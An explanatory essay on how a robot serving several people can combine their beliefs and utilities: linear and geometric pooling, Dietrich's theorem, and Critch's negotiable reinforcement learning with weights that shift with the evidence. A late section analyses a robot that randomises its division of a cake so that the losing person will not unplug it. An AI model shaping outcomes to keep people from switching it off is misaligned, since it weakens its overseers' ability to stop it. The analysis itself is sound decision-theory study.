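The designers of Ana and Ben's robot have two main ways to combine the humans' beliefs and utilities. Under direct aggregation, each human works out their expected utility from their own beliefs, and the robot adds the results. Starting the job scores 0.4, so the robot starts. Under separate aggregation, the robot combines the beliefs into one probability and the utilities into one utility function, then calculates an expected utility from the two. Starting scores −0.5, so the robot refuses. These are the ex ante and ex post approaches from earlier. For a robot that adds utilities, they diverge only when people's beliefs differ.

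Direct aggregation respects every unanimous preference, and the robot only needs to know how each human rates the plans in a common unit, not why. *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* derives a weighted sum of members' expected utilities from assumptions about how a group should decide, and allows members to analyse the same decision in terms of different events and consequences. For example, Ana could base her rating on the strength of the wall and Ben could base his on the price of timber. To combine their beliefs separately from their utilities, the robot would first need a single list of states covering both factors.

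Direct aggregation can fail when the robot learns something new. Suppose it starts the job and finds that the wall is strong. Both housemates update, and finishing the workshop is now worth 1 to Ana and −2 to Ben. If the robot can still restore the shed without loss, and still gives them equal weight, it abandons the plan that both had wanted it to carry out. To fix this, Critch and Russell let the weights shift with the evidence, which a later section illustrates with a cake.

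A robot that aggregates beliefs and utilities separately has a single set of beliefs to update and a fixed utility function, so whether it keeps to its plans depends on how it forms those beliefs. It can still apply the Pareto condition to results, so if both housemates prefer a workshop to a garden room, the robot does too. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin defends applying the condition to results but not to gambles by distinguishing values from facts. People may have the final say about what they value, but their factual judgments are open to criticism, and a preference between gambles depends on both.

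He also admits that the line is hard to draw, because people's views about results contain factual judgments too. A fortune is worth much less to somebody who knows they will die tomorrow. Ana's utility of 1 for a workshop may itself be an average. Perhaps she sees a 60 per cent chance that she will sell furniture, worth 3 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that the tools will gather dust, worth −2. A robot that puts her chance of selling furniture at 20 per cent would value the workshop at −1 on her behalf if it treated these as two separate results, and at 1 if it treated "a workshop" as one result. Separate aggregation therefore keeps or replaces Ana's optimistic estimate depending on how finely the designers describe the results. John Broome and others have argued that this undermines the ex post approach, since any result can be broken down into further uncertain ones. Mongin considers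 the criticism powerful but still prefers the ex post approach, with heavy qualifications, because he thinks the ex ante approach has worse foundations.

Separate aggregation also requires the robot to learn each person's probabilities and utilities separately, but it may see only which plans they prefer. And it leaves open which probability the robot should use for the wall. According to Mongin, supporters of the ex post approach say at most that the observer should take all relevant information into account, which may or may not include Ana's and Ben's forecasts. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) and other papers go further and weaken the Pareto condition just enough to derive a rule for combining beliefs, which the next section covers.

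## Rules for combining beliefs when unanimity is given less force

Ana and Ben agree that the robot should start work on the shed, but only because they disagree about the wall. If the robot did not have to follow agreements like this one, it could combine their beliefs and their utilities without making either of them a dictator. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) proposed a Pareto condition that covers only plans whose results depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This condition requires the robot to be indifferent between two gambles on a fair coin if Ana and Ben both are, but it doesn't require the robot to start on the shed.

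They prove that a robot that maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the humans' utilities (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Averaging probabilities in this way is called linear pooling:

P(s) = w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s), where the weights sum to one.

The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to gambles with agreed odds. The part about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition covers only events whose probabilities people agree on. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. Suppose the robot prefers curry to soup. "Curry if the event occurs, otherwise soup" is exactly as good for each human as the same plan with the dishes swapped, so the robot must be indifferent between the two plans. It must therefore also give the event a probability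 of 50 per cent. In Savage's framework, many such events are made up of parts whose probabilities people disagree about, and the robot can match everyone on all these events only if its probabilities are a weighted average of the humans' probabilities.

The condition leaves the weights open and even allows negative ones, which stronger conditions like those of Harsanyi and Mongin exclude.

### A duel before and after the news

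Gilboa and colleagues illustrate their condition with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. They argue only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that it should be stopped. Dietrich changes the numbers and adds a piece of news. Both men value winning at 1 and calling off the duel at 0, but the cautious man values losing at −5 and the reckless man values it at 0. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the cautious man wins and −2 if the reckless man wins.

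There are three possible states. The cautious man may be stronger, in which case he wins. Otherwise the reckless man wins, either because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. The table includes a second way to combine probabilities, geometric pooling, which multiplies them instead of adding them:

P(s) = p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ / C.

The weights again sum to one, and C rescales the results so that they also sum to one. For two people with equal weights, the rule takes the square root of the product of their probabilities.

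| Before the news | Cautious man stronger | Reckless man stronger | Better weapon | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reckless man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |

Both men want to fight, but both pooling rules reject the duel. Then everyone learns that the reckless man does not have a better weapon, and each man updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

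| After the news | Cautious man stronger | Reckless man stronger | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Reckless man | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool of the men's new probabilities | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Old linear pool, updated by Bayes' rule | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Geometric pool, by either method | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A group that pools linearly values the duel at −0.19 and still rejects it. If it had instead applied Bayes' rule to its own earlier probabilities, it would have valued the duel at about +0.08 and accepted. Before the news, the group would have approved the plan "fight if there is no better weapon", which it now refuses to carry out. A bookmaker could exploit this change. Before the news, the group would pay up to 83 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the cautious man is stronger, with a refund if there is a better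 weapon. After the news, it would sell the ticket back for 73 pence.

The geometric group moves from −0.74 to +0.01, which is what Bayes' rule requires.

### Why geometric pooling and updating can be done in either order

When people learn that an event has occurred, they rule out the states outside it, but the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining states stays the same. The cautious man always thinks he is 17 times as likely to be the stronger man as the weaker, while the reckless man thinks the two are equally likely. A geometric pool raises each person's ratio to the power of that person's weight, then multiplies the results. With weights of one half, the pooled ratio is √17 × √1, or about 4.1, before and after the news.

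A linear pool's ratio falls from 5 to 2.6 after the news. The reckless man's view of who was stronger had little effect on the average before the news, because he put most of his probability on the weapon, but afterwards it counts as much as the cautious man's. Applying Bayes' rule to the old linear pool would instead give the cautious man three quarters of the weight, because he had thought the news three times as likely (0.9 against 0.3). The next section covers rules whose weights shift in this way.

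The conflict between linear pooling and Bayesian updating disappears if everyone gave the new evidence the same probability beforehand, because Bayes' rule then divides everyone's probabilities by the same amount. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) shows more generally that the two can be compatible if we restrict which combinations of opinions may occur.

Geometric pooling also handles evidence that makes some states more likely without ruling any out. Suppose everyone sees a crack in the wall and agrees that it has probability L(s) in state s. Each person multiplies their probability for s by L(s), so the pooled probability is multiplied by L(s) raised to the sum of the weights. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that if the weights sum to one, pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling.

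This argument fails when people hold separate evidence, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 50 per cent belief that a wall is strong. Each tests a different part of it and gets an independent result that is four times as likely if the wall is strong. Both now believe this with 80 per cent probability, and either pool also gives 80 per cent. Someone who knew both results would multiply the odds by 16 and reach 94 per cent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites a related theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting, which shows that, under certain conditions, a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is less confident than it should be. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time.

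### Dietrich's theorem and its price

Dietrich proves that geometric pooling is the only solution under three conditions:

- When everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- If everyone has the same probabilities for all events, the group is indifferent between two plans whenever everyone is.
- Small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

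If there are at least three states, a group that maximises expected utility meets these conditions only if it combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. (With two states, learning that one of them has occurred settles everything, so linear pooling passes as well.)

The proof starts with news that leaves only two possible states, s and t. By the first condition, the group's probability ratio of s to t can depend only on each person's ratio of s to t. For each person and for the group, multiplying the ratio of s to t by the ratio of t to a third state r gives the ratio of s to r. The rule that combines people's ratios into the group's must therefore preserve multiplication. The only continuous rules that do so raise each person's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. These powers are the weights, and they must sum to one because the group must adopt any forecast that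 everyone shares.

The weight given to a person's beliefs can differ from the weight given to their utilities. If Ana is a surveyor, she could have 90 per cent of the weight in judging the wall and half the weight in deciding what to build.

The drawback is that the group may reject a probability on which everyone agrees. One example is the event that either the reckless man is stronger, or the cautious man is stronger and a spinner with a one-in-seven chance of landing on green does so. Before the news, the cautious man gives this event 0.05 + 0.85/7, or 17.1 per cent, and the reckless man gives it 0.15 + 0.15/7, which is also 17.1 per cent. The linear pool gives the same figure, but the geometric pool gives 19.4 per cent. Both men would rather bet on a spinner with an 18 per cent chance than on this event, but a group using the geometric pool would rather bet on the event.

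Dietrich defends this result by arguing that such an agreement can be spurious. The cautious man reaches 17 per cent mainly because he thinks he is probably the stronger man, whereas most of the reckless man's 17 per cent comes from the chance that he is. Mongin and Pivato raise a similar objection to linear pooling, which they call "complementary ignorance". Suppose the flat has a leak that must come from the roof, a pipe or the boiler. Ana has checked the boiler and thinks the roof and the pipe equally likely. Ben has checked the pipe and thinks the roof and the boiler equally likely. Both give the roof 50 per cent, so the condition of Gilboa and colleagues requires the robot to do the same. But together they have ruled out the boiler and the pipe, so the leak must come from the roof. The geometric pool gives the roof 100 per cent, because it gives probability zero to anything either of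 them has ruled out.

### When one person gives an event probability zero

Ana and Ben's zeros about the leak came from checking, but a zero that comes from overconfidence has the same effect. If Ben has some weight and is certain that the wall is weak, the geometric pool also gives this probability 1, however unlikely Ana thinks it is. If Ana is just as certain that the wall is strong, every product is zero and the pool is undefined. Dietrich excludes this case by assuming that at least one state has a positive probability for everyone. He considers this plausible because no rational person would rule out the true state.

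In the geometric pool, a probability close to zero has nearly as much influence as zero itself. If Ana puts the probability of a strong wall at 80 per cent and Ben puts it at 0.1 per cent, the geometric pool gives 6 per cent and the linear pool gives 40 per cent.

The result of geometric pooling also depends on how finely the designers divide the states. With only "strong" and "weak" as options, Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2 pool to 0.5. Suppose the designers split "weak" into "damp" and "rotten".

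| | Strong | Weak because damp | Weak because rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Geometric pool | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The pool's probability for a strong wall rises to 62.5 per cent, although neither housemate has changed their mind. The linear pool stays at 50 per cent. Dietrich replies that people often revise their forecasts when someone points out new possibilities, so a linear pool would not be stable in practice either. This reply is less convincing when people had already considered the finer possibilities and only the robot's list has changed.

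### Pooling beliefs about Ana's type

In the first section's example, Ben was 90 per cent sure that Ana was the tidy type, and the engineers put the probability at 30 per cent. The table shows how these figures change after Ana tidies on Thursday, if everyone agrees that a tidy type would tidy with probability 0.9 and a food type with probability 0.2.

| | Ben | Engineers | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
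|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Thursday | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| After Thursday, updating and then pooling | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| After Thursday, pooling and then updating | – | – | 0.87 | 0.90 |

As we saw, the robot that adds Ana's and Ben's utilities cleans only if this probability is above about 0.88, so it cleans if it pools geometrically and cooks if it pools linearly in either order. Designers who use linear pooling must also decide whether to collect forecasts once and update the average, or to ask everyone again after each observation. This choice makes no difference with geometric pooling, as long as everyone sees the same evidence and interprets it the same way.

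Zero probabilities are a greater danger with types than with walls, because a designer can assign one by accident. Suppose Ben knows that Ana gets migraines and sometimes wants quiet above all else, but the engineers' software lists only the tidy and food types. Leaving a type off the list gives it probability zero, so the geometric pool excludes it permanently, however often Ana asks for quiet. The linear pool gives it half the probability Ben does. Engineers who pool geometrically should give some probability to types that others think possible, even if their own model omits them. Splitting the food type into curry lovers and pizza lovers could also change the geometric pool's probability that Ana is tidy.

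### Utilities that depend on the state

The previous section mentioned Mongin's point that the robot can keep the full ex ante Pareto condition if its utilities vary with the state. This works for any beliefs and utilities that the humans have. Under direct aggregation, plan a scores

Σₛ Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(a, s).

Now choose any probability distribution P that gives every state a positive probability, and define

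U(a, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(a, s) / P(s).

Multiplying U(a, s) by P(s) cancels the division, so the score equals Σₛ P(s) U(a, s). That is the expected utility of a for a robot with beliefs P and utility function U. The robot respects every unanimous preference, and if every weight is positive, nobody is a dictator. Mongin also proves that if utilities may vary freely with the state, satisfying the Pareto condition requires a weighted sum of this form.

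Utilities that vary with the state are natural when the states include types, but P is arbitrary, which causes a problem. Suppose two robots serve Ana alone and pool Ben's and the engineers' original forecasts with equal weights.

| | Probability of tidy type | Tidy type's utilities (clean, cook) | Food type's utilities (clean, cook) | Expected utility (clean, cook) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 0.6 | 6.8, 4 | 4, 8 | 5.68, 5.60 |
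| The other robot | 0.2 | 20.4, 12 | 2, 4 | 5.68, 5.60 |

One robot treats Ana as probably the tidy type, while the other treats her as probably the food type but assumes she would care much more about her evening if she were tidy. The two robots make the same choices, and still do after both update on the same evidence. This is again the problem of comparing the two types' units of utility.

The difference matters once a better forecast is available. If a reliable study estimates a 0.5 probability that Ana is tidy and both robots adopt that number, one robot cooks and the other cleans. A robot with an arbitrary P therefore can't use expert advice about probabilities, and nobody can check whether its forecasts are accurate.

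As the previous section explained, when extra information fixes each person's probabilities, dictatorship returns if their tastes differ enough. Mongin gives an example in which their tastes do not differ enough for this. Each of three people rules out a different one of three states and considers the other two equally likely. Because their tastes are related in every state, an observer who gives each state a probability of one third can respect all their unanimous preferences. Geometric pooling would fail here because every state is ruled out by one of them.

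### Other limits on the Pareto condition

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) divides the ways to avoid the impossibility result into those that relax the rationality requirements on the group and those that weaken the Pareto condition. Most recent proposals weaken the Pareto condition but differ in which agreements they discount.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) try to separate bets from useful ways of sharing risk. Their condition requires that everyone affected prefers the plan, and that there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. In one of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of making 10 million dollars but does not want to risk a million of her own. Barry puts the chance at 30 per cent and is willing to invest the million for half the profit. Both would accept the deal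 if they shared Agnes's forecast, so it meets the condition. The job on the shed does not, because no single forecast would make both Ana and Ben want to start.

The robot can apply this condition without a pooling rule and without knowing anyone's exact probabilities. However, the condition only identifies some plans as improvements. It can't rank all the plans or provide a probability that the wall is strong. The shared belief may also be one that nobody holds.

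*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) also specifies the weights. Its rule averages everyone's beliefs in a linear pool with equal weights, then adds their utilities, with each person's scaled from 0 to 1. In an example with two people, both give a gamble an expected utility of 0.9, while a sure result is worth 0.9 to one and 0.8 to the other. Neither prefers the sure result, but they expect the gamble to turn out in opposite ways. With averaged beliefs and summed utilities, the gamble scores 1 and the sure result 1.7, so the rule chooses the sure result.

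Brandl's main condition applies when someone who was indifferent between all the options comes to prefer one of two plans that the group ranked equally. The group must adopt this preference if the person's beliefs give the results of both plans the same probabilities as the group's earlier beliefs did. The rule has the known defects of linear pooling and of scales from 0 to 1. It also leaves out the beliefs of anyone who is indifferent between all the options, so a surveyor with no stake in the shed would have no influence on the robot's forecast.

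In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) replaces unanimity with each person's right to decide their own affairs. If everyone agrees on the odds of two gambles that differ only in what happens to Ana, the robot must follow Ana's preference. Under further assumptions, the robot must maximise a weighted sum of each person's utility for their own outcomes. Its beliefs must again be a weighted combination of the people's beliefs, though some weights may be negative.

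Mori shows why the housemates must agree on the odds. Suppose two plans affect both housemates, but by Ana's probabilities Ben's chances are the same under either plan, and by Ben's probabilities Ana's chances are the same. Each then believes that the choice affects only their own chances. If they prefer different plans, the robot cannot defer to both. A drawback of Mori's approach is that it ignores what people want for others, even when everyone agrees. It also doesn't help with a shared dinner, because no choice of dish changes the result for only one housemate.

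Two other recent papers let people hold a range of probabilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, agreement counts only if people value the results in the same way, and an agreement to withhold judgment counts too. Suppose a reform is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob if it succeeds and −70 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if success is at least 70 per cent likely. Ann's range is 60 to 80 per cent and Bob's is 20 to 30 per cent, so neither is confident that the reform is at least as good as doing nothing. A robot that used only Ann's highest figure, 80 per cent, would endorse it anyway. To prevent this, for every pair of probabilities, one from Ann's range and one from Bob's, the robot's range must include some average of the two. The robot will then leave many plans unranked, and it still needs a way to choose between them.

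Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, keeps the full Pareto condition and allows for degrees of plausibility. If people's tastes are varied enough, the robot must still ignore someone's utilities unless there is a probability distribution that everyone regards as most plausible. Suppose Ana finds 50 to 60 per cent most plausible for the probability of an event, and Ben finds 61 to 70 per cent most plausible. The robot must ignore Ana's or Ben's utilities, even if each considers the other's figures almost as plausible as their own.

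Mongin and Pivato's two compromises distinguish uncertainty that everyone agrees about, such as a coin toss, from uncertainty they disagree about, such as the state of the wall. The first keeps the full ex ante Pareto condition and gives the robot no probability for the wall, so the robot must still follow unanimous preferences even when the unanimity is spurious. The second applies the condition only to gambles on the coin with the state of the wall held fixed. The robot then has its own probability for the wall, which need not be related to Ana's or Ben's.

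### Using the robot's own beliefs for everyone

If the robot uses its own probabilities to calculate everyone's expected utility, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. The robot can then update by Bayes' rule without a pooling rule. Mongin and Pivato favour their second compromise over linear pooling partly because it avoids spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance.

However, the robot may then override people who agree about everything. Suppose Ben comes to share Ana's taste for a workshop, and both are 90 per cent sure that the wall is strong. Starting the job is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to each of them. If the robot's own probability is 50 per cent, it values the job at −0.5 and refuses. Both linear and geometric pooling would let the job go ahead, and the refusal violates even Dietrich's minimal version of the Pareto condition. The refusal is easy to defend if the robot has drilled into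 the wall and found rot, though it should then tell them, but much harder to justify if the robot only started from a different prior.

A better version of this approach treats people's forecasts as evidence. If Ana and Ben tested different parts of the wall and both say 80 per cent, the robot can conclude that the probability is 94 per cent. If both got their figure from the same surveyor, the robot should stay at 80 per cent. It therefore needs a model of where people's opinions come from and how much they overlap, which a pooling rule doesn't require. According to *Every pooling rule has its world*, studies that combine the answers of several language models usually leave out this overlap.

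The same method works for types. Suppose the engineers give the robot a starting probability of 30 per cent that Ana is tidy, and Ben is three times as likely to say "90 per cent" if she is tidy as if she is not. When Ben says it, the robot multiplies the odds by three, which raises its probability to 56 per cent. The result still depends on the engineers' 30 per cent. If they disagree about that figure and have no further evidence to share, they need a pooling rule to set it.

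## Policies whose weights shift with the evidence

The rules in the previous section give the robot a single set of probabilities and let it ignore some agreements between its humans. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead described a robot that respects every unanimous preference but has no single set of beliefs. It uses Ana's beliefs to judge how good each plan is for Ana, and Ben's beliefs to judge how good it is for Ben. Over time, it gives more weight to whoever better predicted what it observes. Critch and Russell developed the idea further, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested it in a simulation.

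Dai (2008) had raised the underlying problem nine years earlier in a mailing-list post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Dai noticed that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory might refuse to merge into a third rational AI, yet agree to merge into an irrational one.

### Dividing a cake of unknown colour

In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

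If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to splitting.

A robot that adds utilities with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Whatever the colour, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). If r is below one third, Bob gets every cake. If r is above two thirds, Alice gets every cake, and in between the robot always splits. At exactly one third, splitting ties with giving Bob everything. The robot could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half, so she would expect 20 at most. The same is true of Bob when r is two thirds. With any fixed weights, therefore, at least one of them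 expects 20 or less.

Now suppose the weights start equal and can change. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. The table shows how the robot then scores its options, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. The second row shows what happens if Alice and Bob are each only 60 per cent sure of their colour.

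| Confidence | Weights after a red cake | Alice gets it all | Split | Bob gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.9 and 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| 60 per cent | 0.6 and 0.4 | 18 | 20 | 12 |

When Alice and Bob are each 90 per cent confident, the robot gives Alice the cake, as the bet requires. When they are each 60 per cent confident, it splits the cake. Both would have wanted that in advance, because the bet would have been worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each. The robot switches from splitting to betting when their confidence passes two thirds, which is also when they start to prefer the bet.

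### The theorem

Desai and colleagues call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both humans, each judging by their own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows a certain rule for some pair of starting weights w₁ and w₂, which cannot be negative and must sum to one. At each step, the robot chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

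Here o is everything the robot has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability the first human initially assigned to those observations, assuming the robot would act as it has, so predicting those actions doesn't increase anyone's weight. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the first human's expected utility, after that human updates on o, if the robot takes action a and then follows the policy. The same definitions apply to the second human, and the result extends to any number of people.

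If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they always give the observations the same probability, so the ratio between their weights never changes and the robot follows Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they have different beliefs but the same utilities, the robot acts as if it had formed a linear pool of their beliefs at the start and updated that pool by Bayes' rule. If they differ in both, each person's beliefs and utilities gain or lose weight together.

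With shifting weights, Ana and Ben's robot no longer abandons the job on the shed when it finds that the wall is strong. Ana had given a strong wall a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.2, so their weights, which started equal, become 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. Finishing the workshop now scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 and restoring the shed scores 0, so the robot finishes the workshop.

Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Suppose the robot sees a new cake every day. Alice thinks each one has a 60 per cent chance of being red, Bob thinks 40 per cent, and neither learns from earlier cakes. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. If 60 of the first hundred cakes are red, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000. The robot then follows Alice's preferences in almost everything it does,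 including decisions unrelated to cake.

Economists had already found this pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation in their model, only beliefs and patience determine whose consumption eventually vanishes. Other things being equal, the survivors are people who learn by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start. Bob could therefore protect himself by revising his forecast as the cakes arrive.

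### The proof

The proof turns the problem of serving two people into the problem of serving one.

1. By the supporting-line argument from the section on Harsanyi, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂] for some weights. Each expectation covers the whole policy and uses that person's initial beliefs.
2. Imagine a coin that lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂. If it lands on "Alice", the world works as Alice believes and the robot's payoff is Alice's utility. If it lands on "Bob", the same is true of Bob. The robot never sees the coin. A policy's expected payoff in this imaginary problem is exactly the sum in step 1.
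3. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the best policies for a single decision maker who faces the imaginary problem. Such a decision maker can plan one step at a time, always choosing the action with the highest expected payoff given the observations so far.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on "Alice" is now proportional to w₁ · P₁(o), and the probability that it landed on "Bob" is proportional to w₂ · P₂(o). Averaging the two payoffs with these probabilities gives the formula in the theorem.

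In the cake example, the coin starts fair. After a red cake, the probability that it landed on "Alice" is 0.9.

### The hidden coin and type probabilities

The coin is much like uncertainty about a person's type, such as whether Ana is the tidy type or the food type. The robot acts as if it served one person who is either an "Alice type" or a "Bob type", with the weights as the probabilities of the two types.

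But Ana really has a type, and the robot could learn it by asking her, whereas nobody ever tossed the coin. Critch calls it a fiction that links "is" with "ought". In the imaginary problem, either Alice is right about the world and the robot ought to pursue her utility, or Bob is right and it ought to pursue his. A real red cake is evidence about the colour of cakes. It doesn't show that Alice's wish for cake matters more than Bob's, and Bob wants the cake as much as before. (Critch speculates that someone who shifted between several moral outlooks in this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.)

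Starting weights are also terms of an agreement, so the robot can't estimate them from data. If a survey found that most people have tastes like Alice's, a robot serving one human of unknown type would have reason to raise the probability of that type. But a robot serving both Alice and Bob would break its agreement with Bob if it raised Alice's weight for the same reason.

The rule can still help when people disagree about someone's type. Ben gives a 90 per cent probability that Ana is the tidy type, which implies a 0.83 probability that she would tidy on Thursday. The engineers give 30 per cent, which implies 0.41. Both forecasts start with equal weight. Once Ana tidies, Ben's weight rises to 0.67 and the engineers' falls to 0.33. The robot's probability that she is the tidy type rises to 0.87, the same as if it had pooled the forecasts linearly and then updated.

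The results are harder to defend when the designers also disagree about values. Farah thought that Ana was probably the musical housemate and gave Ana's utility four times the weight of Ben's. Greg thought the reverse on both points. If the robot gives the two designers equal weight and then learns that Ana is musical, Farah's weight rises to 0.8. The music room then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so the robot builds it. Farah's correct guess about Ana's tastes has given her more influence over how much each housemate should count, though it is no evidence that she was right about the ethics.

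### The experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the method in FrozenLake, a simulated grid of ice that an agent must cross to reach a goal. They added a second goal so that the agent could serve two humans. The first human wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20 per cent chance of sending it to the wrong neighbouring square. They computed the agent's policy in advance with a standard planning method, then tested the agent on ice that behaved as one human or the other believed.

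On ice where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first human's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, the ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the first move failed. The first human had considered failure impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

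Being certain is even riskier here than under geometric pooling. In a geometric pool, a person who assigns a state zero probability removes that state from consideration, but here a zero can permanently reduce the person's own weight to zero. If the first human had given each move a 1 per cent chance of failing, the slip would have cut their relative weight by a factor of 20, and about fourteen successful moves would have restored it.

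The researchers also estimated how the losing human would view the agent's progress by running 100 simulations from each position, using that human's beliefs. On the reliable ice, the second human kept expecting a good result until the agent turned away from goal 2, when those expectations fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first human's expectations fell sharply after one move.

These runs illustrate the theorem, but they involve no real people and only a small grid. NIPS reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) pointed out in their published reviews that the agent could always see its position, whereas the theory also covers agents that can't. One reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent plans with models that the humans supply and does not learn from rewards.

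### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem does not specify the starting weights. The table shows what the robot does with the cake for every starting weight except those on the boundaries, where the robot is indifferent between two policies.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | Bob | 18 | 29 |
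| 2/11 to 9/11 | Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |

All five policies are Pareto optimal, including the two that give one person every cake. Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality alone is not enough, since nobody would expect two nations to agree to a system that served only one of them. Alice and Bob also have to bargain over the weights and agree on units for their utilities.

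Each person also has a fallback, what they expect to get if negotiations fail. Suppose Bob's is worth 20. If Alice's weight is exactly 9/11, the robot is indifferent between splitting a green cake and giving Bob all of it. It could do either, or choose between them at random with any odds, so Bob's expected utility could be anything from 18 to 27. Bob would reject anything below 20, but these weights allow it. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that each pair of weights leads to a single result.

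People may also reject a Pareto-optimal policy because it seems unfair. One NIPS reviewer doubted that the humans would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fair plan to an efficient one that favours someone else.

### When the loser wants to leave

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, although half of it would still be worth 20 to him. Critch and Russell think such bets could make contracts more attractive, provided people still uphold the contracts after losing. Desai and colleagues recognise that the losing side may be tempted to end the cooperation.

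If the loser can insist on an even split after seeing the cake, both people get 20, as they would without the bet. Suppose instead that the loser can unplug the robot after seeing the cake, which would leave each person with only 10. The robot can remove the loser's reason to unplug it by tossing a coin between splitting the cake and giving it all to the winner. The loser then expects 10 and the winner 25. Before seeing the cake, each person expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than under the full bet but more than the 20 from splitting. This works only if nobody can unplug the robot after the toss.

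In a podcast interview (Filan, 2020), Critch said he did not present the theorem as a guide to how shared systems should behave, and called it "simultaneously a negative result". His main concern was cooperation. If two countries can't find a plan for a shared AI system that each prefers to building its own, they may race each other instead. A race is more likely if the plan gives one side less than it could without hurting the other, which is a reason to look for Pareto-optimal plans.

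But Critch also saw a conflict between cooperation and fairness. A person with inaccurate beliefs agrees to the policy because those beliefs make it look good, then keeps losing influence for as long as the system runs. He thought the most likely harm from his paper was that someone would adopt the formula as it stands and people would sign up without understanding what they were risking.

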